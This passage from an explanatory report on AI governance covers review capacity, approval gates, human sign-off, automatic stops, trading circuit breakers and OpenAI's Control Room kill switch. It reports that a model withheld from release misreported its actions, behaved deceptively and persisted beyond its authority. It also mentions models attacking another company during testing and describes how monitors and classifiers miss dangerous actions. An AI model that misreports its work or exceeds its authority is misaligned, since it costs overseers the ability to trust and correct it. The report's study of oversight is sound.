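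Evidence from public code is patchier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. AI-written pull requests received a review from someone other than their author less often than other pull requests did, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. He et al. found no such gap when they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, so the difference may partly reflect who uses AI and for which tasks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests from AI agents to popular projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment.

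Reviewers can use AI to decide where to spend their time. In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts deserved attention. Only 13% used it to choose between pull requests, although a team with a long queue could gain the most from this use. Such a team would depend on the AI to recognise a dangerous change, and researchers have only begun to test how well automated reviewers find faults.

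The company in the study set a target that counted only merged pull requests, so it never had to choose openly between a longer queue and less review. He et al. advise companies to set targets for the share and depth of human review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The refund shop could let changes to its internal reports go live after automated tests, leaving its reviewers free for changes that affect payments.

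### The reported sign-off rule at Amazon

In March 2026, news reports suggested that Amazon had added an approval gate for AI-assisted changes. Its shopping site had suffered four severe incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. According to a Financial Times report on an e-mail from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

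Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents obtained by CNBC point to a less specific change. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, and that it would introduce "controlled friction" into deployments affecting the site's most critical parts. The Financial Times reported that an early version of a meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting.

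Amazon may have slowed its most critical deployments without requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change. The report that it did require this approval is disputed, so it can't be used as an example of a company adopting senior sign-off, much less as evidence that sign-off prevents outages.

Such a rule would also probably create a long queue. A company has few senior engineers, they have other work, and AI increases the number of changes they would have to read. DORA warns against this response to failures, because slower approval leads to larger and riskier batches of changes. Requiring extra checks only for critical parts of the site would add far fewer cases to the queue.

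A second signature might not have prevented the wiki incident, since a senior engineer could have trusted the same advice. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. A technical limit on how much of the site one engineer can affect at once would address that directly, without making anyone wait for approval.

### Stage gates for frontier models

A developer of frontier models can divide one large approval into several smaller ones by expanding access to a model in stages. OpenAI described three stages in November 2026. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed computing environments (sandboxes), and OpenAI believes frontier training should have no live internet access. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work, and in the external stage, people outside the company can use it. The model needs a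 safety review before each new stage.

Each review assesses whether the protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, when staff know least about how the model will behave, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. Once the model has wider access, its own reliability and the controls in the surrounding system become more important.

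More dangerous models need safeguards earlier. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. A gate before release can be too late, as in the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's models attacked another company while still being tested.

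OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a gate within the training stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risk of a particular system. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

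A safety case requires the developer to show why a system is safe enough, so an unfinished argument is a reason to delay approval. At an ordinary gate, the reviewer looks for reasons to refuse, and may approve the proposal if they find none before time runs out. The reviewer of a safety case still has to test the argument, and can miss a weak step in a long document.

In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that the behaviour of new AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of older industries. By November, it said it had introduced them as one of its new processes, so it's too early to say how rigorous they are or how long a review takes.

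OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra publicly failed the last gate. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

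The decision involved a trade-off in how the model behaves. Jain said a model has to stay within its scope but also avoid "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting, which helps customers who want a long task finished, but an agent that persists beyond its authority can do more damage before anyone notices.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch only weeks before the date, which is better evidence of a working gate than a written policy. But it is one case, and the public account comes mostly from the company and from press reports about its tests. Even so, the contrast with the unreviewed Bing tests of 2022 is large.

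OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but says they give it greater confidence. It also paused some internal training in 2026. Approving a model in stages can reduce the losses from such delays, because a model that isn't ready for the public may still be safe enough for employees to use, and their use produces evidence for the next review. The refund shop's trials on 1% of requests work the same way, since the shop starts to benefit from a change while it is still finding out whether a full launch would be safe.

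Faster model development can overload these gates too. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still conduct slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. Automated tests let a gate handle more routine cases, which frees scarce experts to look for dangers the tests miss.

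Competition also makes waiting harder. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Without such conditions, companies could cite each other's launches as a reason to shorten their reviews.

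## Using human reviewers for individual decisions

Once a system has been approved, an organisation may also want people to check some of its individual decisions, such as whether to refuse a refund or delete a file.

### Before, during or after the decision

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, which engineers often call having a "human in the loop". This is the only kind of human review that can prevent the first mistake. It also delays every case, including the great majority that the system got right.

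Alternatively, a supervisor can watch the system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. Decisions then take effect without waiting for review, and one person can cover thousands of them. But a supervisor mostly sees totals and alarms, so this works best for faults that change a total, such as one that causes a sudden rise in refunds. The harm also has to build up slowly enough for a person to react.

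Reviewers can also check decisions after they take effect. Nobody has to wait for the review, and a reviewer can spend an hour on a difficult case. This suits decisions that the organisation can reverse, because any harm will have begun before the review.

The refund shop could combine all of these. It might require approval for refunds above £500, have a duty manager watch the hourly total, and recheck a sample of the other decisions each week. (The shop's figures are again invented.)

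### How many reviewers it would take

If each of the shop's 7,200 decisions an hour took two minutes to review, the shop would need 240 reviewers working at once. Covering nights and weekends would take about 1,000 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At £15 an hour each, the 240 reviewers would cost £3,600 an hour, two and a half times what the faulty update lost.

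The shop could manage with 10 reviewers if each decision took them five seconds. A company that promises human review but pays for only 10 reviewers will get five-second reviews regardless of its policy.

### How review turns into routine approval

High volume wears reviewers down, partly because most of the decisions they see are correct. If 0.5% of the shop's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 an hour will see a wrong one about every seven hours. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.5% of the time, so the reviewer and their manager may both fail to notice when the reviewer stops reading.

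Time pressure makes this worse. Approving a decision usually takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. If managers count cases per hour, careful reviewers look slow.

Reviewers also tend to defer to a system's suggestion, even when they have evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias. Extra time doesn't necessarily prevent it, because a reviewer can spend that time looking for reasons why the system is right. The shop could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. This is slower, but doing it for a small share of cases would show how much the suggestion sways them.

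Reviewers sometimes lack the information they need to disagree with the system. For example, a reviewer who sees a claim for damaged goods and the system's decision, but not the customer's photograph, can only guess whether the decision is right.

Some executives no longer trust this kind of review. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Shadman Zafar, who runs an investment firm, calls the human in the loop the "comfort food" of AI governance. He wants people to design and verify the limits on a system instead of reviewing individual decisions. He was giving an opinion on a conference panel, but there is some evidence that human approval can become superficial.

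### Cigna's claim reviews

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for certain low-cost tests and treatments. Software compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policy covers that treatment for that diagnosis, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide such cases.

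In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 30 doctors working full time for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

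The reporting suggests several reasons the reviews were so short. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Two former doctors said the claims lacked basic information, such as the patient's gender. Former executives said Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them, because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these treatments.

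Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said PxDx speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna said it uses PxDx for about 50 tests and procedures, always after the patient has had the treatment. It said it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna also said the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

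The 94% and the 1.2 seconds can both be true, because no doctor looks at the claims that Cigna pays automatically. The dispute is about the other claims. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna says that a physician reviews these individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also mentioned batches of 50, so the two accounts differ mainly on what the doctor does with a batch.

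In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It also argues that its doctors can work efficiently because they rely on policies that draw on medical research. That may be true, but if the policy already determines the outcome, the doctor's signature adds little protection.

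Cigna also says its doctors can overturn a denial on appeal, but an internal document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, 1,000 wrong denials would lead to about 50 appeals, so a company can't conclude from a low number of appeals that its reviewers are doing well.

A doctor who considers a case individually can still get it wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

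Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had done so because doctors used the software. The judge rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He wrote that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm make the decision, even if "a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only licensed health professionals to issue denials based on medical necessity.

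At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so his ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six patients, because Cigna's evidence showed their claims had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

A fourth patient left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two patients remain. They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for that request in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

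### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. People seem to be more critical when a question is larger and comes up less often, though they may have rejected some plans because they were clumsy rather than dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

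To test what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that sorts actions into safe and dangerous blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

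The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring a person's approval as well would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting the user at every step.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers had none of their own work to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since Claude Code is more useful to customers when it can run longer without stopping. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the setting was just as artificial at the start.

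In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this "auto mode", Claude Code can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because the user can inspect and undo the edits. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands. After it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

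Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

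### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

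Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a supervisor who can really intervene may be enough. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

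Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if it needs to for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. A decision about a £40 refund is probably too minor to count, but closing a customer's account might count.

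In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. In the case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency arrived at the score.

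The judgment concerned two separate companies, but a company whose own staff almost always follow a score runs a similar risk. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Neither the guidance nor the two laws set a minimum time per case. A company that relies on human review should therefore record how long reviewers spend, what information they see and how often they overrule the system.

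### Sending fewer cases to people

Reviewers can do a better job if they see fewer cases and have longer for each. If the shop sent them only the 2% of refund requests that are largest or least certain, they would get 144 an hour. Each of 24 reviewers would then handle six an hour and could spend ten minutes on each.

The shop can easily tell which requests are large, but it will have more trouble telling which are uncertain, because an AI system can be confident and wrong. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) argues that an AI's own confidence should not determine how much authority it gets, and that organisations should rely mainly on evidence they have checked independently. In his simulations, a policy that adjusted the AI's authority as evidence came in did best in most conditions, but when the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on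 an established method did better. Dixon designed both the winning policy and the measure of success, so the results offer only modest support. The shop can test the idea with little effort by checking whether the system is right 95% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure.

Another approach is to automate decisions only where the rules are clear. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied more than 193,000 decisions about whether to remove content from Reddit, where both of them work. An AI model checked whether the written rules supported each decision and whether the rules were ambiguous. They would automate a group of decisions only if the rules supported at least 90% of them and were ambiguous for no more than 15%. By their estimate, this would automate 78.6% of decisions and reduce risk by 64.9%. They tested this method only on past decisions, and Reddit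 had not put it into use.

Their results also show why a disagreement between a person and a machine isn't always an error. In one sample, Reddit's human moderators and an AI model disagreed on 6,760 decisions, and the rules supported the AI's choice in 80.6% of them. Sometimes the rules allowed either answer, and in other cases the moderators were applying unwritten customs. These figures depend on the AI auditor reading the rules correctly, but a company that counts every disagreement as a mistake will probably misjudge its reviewers, its system or both.

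### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Other organisations can copy the method in Anthropic's experiment. The refund shop could slip decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Airports test security staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Approving a planted error must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text on the testers' screens was dangerous.

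The shop can also use the results to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and stop 90 real ones a week, there are probably about 150 real errors a week, and about 60 get through. This estimate only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise old examples, so the shop should keep adding new ones from its own past mistakes.

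A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how well an individual reviewer catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If most reviewers miss the same error, the organization should first check whether they had the time and information to find it.

### What a random sample can show

If nobody reviews most decisions in advance, the shop can check a random sample afterwards. Suppose an employee rechecks 300 decisions and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of picking 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives this limit approximately.

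| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% error rate would still mean about 1,700 wrong decisions a day at the shop. A sample of 300 decisions would miss even the faulty update about 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the employee recognises every error. The limit rises from 1% to 2% if they notice only half, and to about 7% if they notice as few as Anthropic's testers did. The shop should therefore plant known errors in its samples too.

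Random samples are especially poor at finding rare, severe faults. Suppose one decision in 50,000 sends £10,000 to a fraudster. The shop would make about 3.5 such payments a day and lose £34,560, the same as its daily loss from the faulty update. A sample of 300 decisions would have a 0.6% chance of including one of these payments. For a 95% chance, the employee would have to check about 150,000 decisions, most of a day's output.

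The shop would do better to check every payment above £1,000 and sample the rest. It would still miss severe harm that looks ordinary in the records, such as a refused £40 refund that also labels an honest customer a fraudster. The shop may learn of such a case only if the customer complains, so someone with the authority to remove fraud labels should read every complaint about them.

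## Setting limits and automatic stops in advance

Some faults cause harm before anyone can review them. An organisation needs an automatic stop for these faults, a control that halts or limits a system when it crosses a preset threshold, without waiting for a person. The committee chooses the threshold at an ordinary meeting, where members have time to read the papers and disagree, and software then applies it to every decision. A committee that meets once a month can therefore limit a system that makes two decisions a second, provided its members have foreseen roughly what might go wrong.

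For each automatic stop, the organisation has to choose a signal, set the threshold, specify what the software will do, test the stop, and decide who may change or override it.

### Choosing a signal

The refund shop might start by counting the refunds it pays each hour. Suppose it approves 70% of its 7,200 hourly requests, or 5,040. (The shop's figures are still invented.) Chance alone typically moves that total by about 39 in either direction, and the faulty update from the earlier example adds only 36, so it would be hard to spot in an hourly count. The extra refunds would stand out over a whole day, but by then the shop would have lost £34,560.

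A narrower signal works better, such as the number of refunds paid each hour on orders that the shop has already refunded in full. Suppose this number is normally about one, and the faulty update raises it to 37. The shop should take this count from its payment records, because a fault in the refund system could also affect the system's own reports.

### Setting the threshold

The committee can set a stopping threshold by working backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. The shop could tolerate a loss of £500, which gave it 21 minutes to stop a fault, and it aimed to stop an ordinary one in about 10. It could stop the system after five duplicate refunds within any ten minutes. The faulty version would reach that threshold in its first ten minutes about three times in four, after wrongly paying about £200. In normal operation, five duplicates would occur that close together by chance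 only about once in four years.

Few signals separate faults from normal operation so clearly. Suppose instead that the software compares total payouts with a forecast every minute, and wrongly detects a fault in 0.1% of its checks. It makes 1,440 checks a day, so it halts the system needlessly about 1.4 times a day, or 526 times a year. If each false halt costs £200 in staff time and delayed refunds, the total is about £105,000 a year. If the shop has ten real faults a year, and each would otherwise run for five hours and cost £7,200, the stop can save at most £72,000 a year, so the shop would be better off without it.

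Fewer than 2% of those halts would be for real faults, so the duty manager would probably learn to restart the system without looking. The shop could require two failed checks in a row before a halt. If the false alarms were unrelated, that would reduce them to about one every two years, but each real fault would run for one more minute and cost another £24. However, false alarms often share a cause. During a sale, payouts might stay above the forecast for hours, so both checks would be wrong. A second check based on a different signal would help more.

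OpenAI uses several layers to monitor its own models for unauthorised behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a lightweight first screen is designed to miss fewer problems at the expense of some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines what the screen flags, and an investigative agent looks more closely at anything that still seems suspicious. False alarms in the early layers are acceptable because they only trigger another check. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first screen doesn't flag, to help find what the screen misses.

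### Choosing the action

A halt is only one of the things software can do when a system crosses a threshold.

| Action | Example at the refund shop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Hold each refund for two hours before paying it | Every customer waits longer |
| Restrict | Pay only refunds below £100 automatically | Staff have to decide the rest |
| Roll back | Restore last week's instructions | The shop loses the improvements, and the old version may be faulty too |
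| Halt | Pay nothing until someone restarts the system | Honest customers get no refunds |

A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a milder action, so milder actions can have more sensitive thresholds. The shop could hold payments after three duplicate refunds and halt the system after five. Each action also needs resources. If a tenth of requests were for £100 or more, restricting the system would send 720 requests an hour to staff. At two minutes per request, the shop would need 24 people to decide them.

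OpenAI sometimes blocks a single action and sometimes pauses a whole session. In its coding agent, Codex, an automated reviewer can reject an action, and OpenAI says that Codex then often finds a safer way to continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the decision to resume rests with the person who wants the work finished.

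### Testing the stop

The shop can first run the rule on last year's records to see how often it would have halted the system and whether it would have caught the known faults. The shop can then set the rule to send only alerts for a few weeks before letting it halt the system.

These tests show whether the threshold is sensible, but the shop also has to test whether crossing it stops the system. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September 2026, one of OpenAI's training runs was expected to stop automatically after an alert but did not, and a person ended it two and a half hours later.

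A company that buys its AI from a supplier should check what the supplier's monitor does. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping, and that for some requests its monitor can only send alerts. When the monitor does block a request, the customer's own software has to stop sending further actions. The commentator Alex Goryachev suggests asking when someone last tested the stop from end to end. He claims, without citing a survey, that most organisations deploying agents could name a policy but not the date of their last test.

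### Changing and overriding a limit

People under pressure will want to loosen a limit, and sometimes they will be right. On the busiest day of a sale, the shop's payout limit might block thousands of legitimate refunds. The committee could let the system's owner tighten a limit alone but require the head of fraud to agree before loosening it. An override could expire after four hours, so that a forgotten exception doesn't become permanent. If managers override the same stop every week, the committee should reconsider the threshold.

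### Limits in securities trading

Securities regulators have the most developed rules for automatic limits because, long before companies used AI agents, trading algorithms could lose a firm's capital in minutes.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges. Before an order leaves, the broker's software must reject it if it would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an implausible price or size. Each broker chooses its own limits, but the controls must generally be under its direct and exclusive control, so customers can't loosen them. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under this rule.

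The EU's equivalent for algorithmic trading is RTS 6, formally Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before sending them. They also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any trading venue or all of them. The kill functionality can't reverse completed trades, so it works best alongside limits that block bad orders.

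Firms covered by RTS 6 must monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in five seconds. The people who receive the alert must act "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no fixed deadline for them.

Under RTS 6, compliance staff must also have access to the kill function at all times, or be able to contact someone who does, so they don't have to wait for a monthly report before acting. After a preset number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch off until a designated employee re-enables it. A firm may send an order that its own limits blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

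Every year, the firm assesses its own systems. Risk staff write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) examine it, and senior managers approve it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A committee could use almost the same stress test for an AI system, since it would show whether the automatic stop still works when volume is unusually high.

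Exchanges add pauses that apply to everyone:

| Control | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Order exceeds a preset limit or looks like a mistake | Broker rejects it before it reaches the exchange |
| RTS 6 alert | Unexpected activity by an algorithm | Alert within five seconds, then staff act |
| US single-stock pause | Price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
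| US market-wide pause | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| US market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 15 seconds in the single-stock rule allow time for a brief price jump to reverse, much like the shop's second check. The market-wide pause took effect on four days in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. Prices might have stabilised anyway, so this doesn't show that the pauses prevented larger falls.

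A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause when its main share index moved 5%, and a closure for the day at 7%. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the scheme, saying the thresholds had a "magnet effect" in which some investors hurried to trade before the market closed and pushed prices towards the limit. The refund shop could cause a similar rush if it announced that it would halt refunds whenever claims rose sharply.

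### Staged release and automatic rollback

Software companies often limit the harm from a new version by releasing it in stages. The shop could send 1% of requests to the new version, then 10%, then half, then all of them. At each stage, software compares the new version's results with the old version's over the same hours, so a busy day affects both equally. If the new version does worse by more than a preset margin, the software sends every request back to the old one.

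If a new version approved every request, including the 30% it should refuse, it would lose £1,440 a minute after a full release, or £7,200 if detection and rollback took five minutes. At the 1% stage, the same five minutes would cost £72.

A subtle fault is harder to catch this way. At the 1% stage, the version that pays duplicate refunds would pay only about one duplicate every three hours, so a one-hour trial would miss the fault about 70% of the time. The shop would need roughly 14 hours to see five duplicates, and would have to count them over the whole stage instead of over ten minutes. Small stages are therefore safer only if they last long enough. The shop's developers make just two changes a week, so a day at 1% would barely delay them.

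Staged release also protects against faults that a rollback can't repair. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Many could no longer start properly, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, but not smaller, more frequent updates like this one. It promised afterwards to stage these too.

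A rollback can also fail if the new version stores customers' records differently, because the old version may be unable to read them.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes an automatic stop for the company's research on AI models. A central system tracks every research job that uses a model's output, including training, testing and data processing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

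ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and returns an identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output, it sends that number to an inference engine, which runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before it produces anything.
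4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as stopped.
5. Engines then refuse the job's requests.

The refusal applies to every engine and model the job uses. The job's own code can keep running, but it gets no more output from them.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs. The engines use fewer, more uniform pieces of software, so one check there covers all the research jobs, even those with bugs. For the same reason, the refund shop should put its limit in the payment service, which its developers rarely change, instead of in the refund system.

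The delay can last up to 35 seconds because OpenAI's system temporarily caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. A job can therefore continue briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. Refreshing permissions more often would stop jobs sooner but increase traffic. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

That would barely have helped in September, when 35 seconds was less than half a percent of the time the training run continued after the alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are counted only from when the order to stop reaches Control Room. If the problem is serious enough, a monitor can give that order without waiting for a person. OpenAI has not published independent tests, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how often a false alarm caused a stop, so outsiders can't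 tell whether its thresholds are well chosen.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it goes offline for any reason, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November, and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

When a control fails closed, any outage in it also stops the work that depends on it. If a control like this worked 99.9% of the time, it would still stop all the research that depends on it for almost nine hours a year. OpenAI can accept that because an experiment can usually wait. The refund shop could probably accept it too if staff handled urgent refunds by hand. But a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency calls would need another way to sort them before it let the system fail closed.

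Monitoring is likely to use more computing power than the stop itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output, though the share varies widely between jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would take about a sixth of the computing power used for output and monitoring combined.

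That cost is worth paying only if the monitoring prevents enough harm. If each refund decision cost the shop 1p in computing power, AI monitoring at 20% would cost about £126,000 a year, which is more than the ten faults it might catch would cost. The rule about duplicate refunds costs almost nothing to run. A committee should use a simple rule where one is enough, and keep AI monitors for systems whose mistakes are too varied for a simple rule to catch.

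### Should governance run at machine speed?

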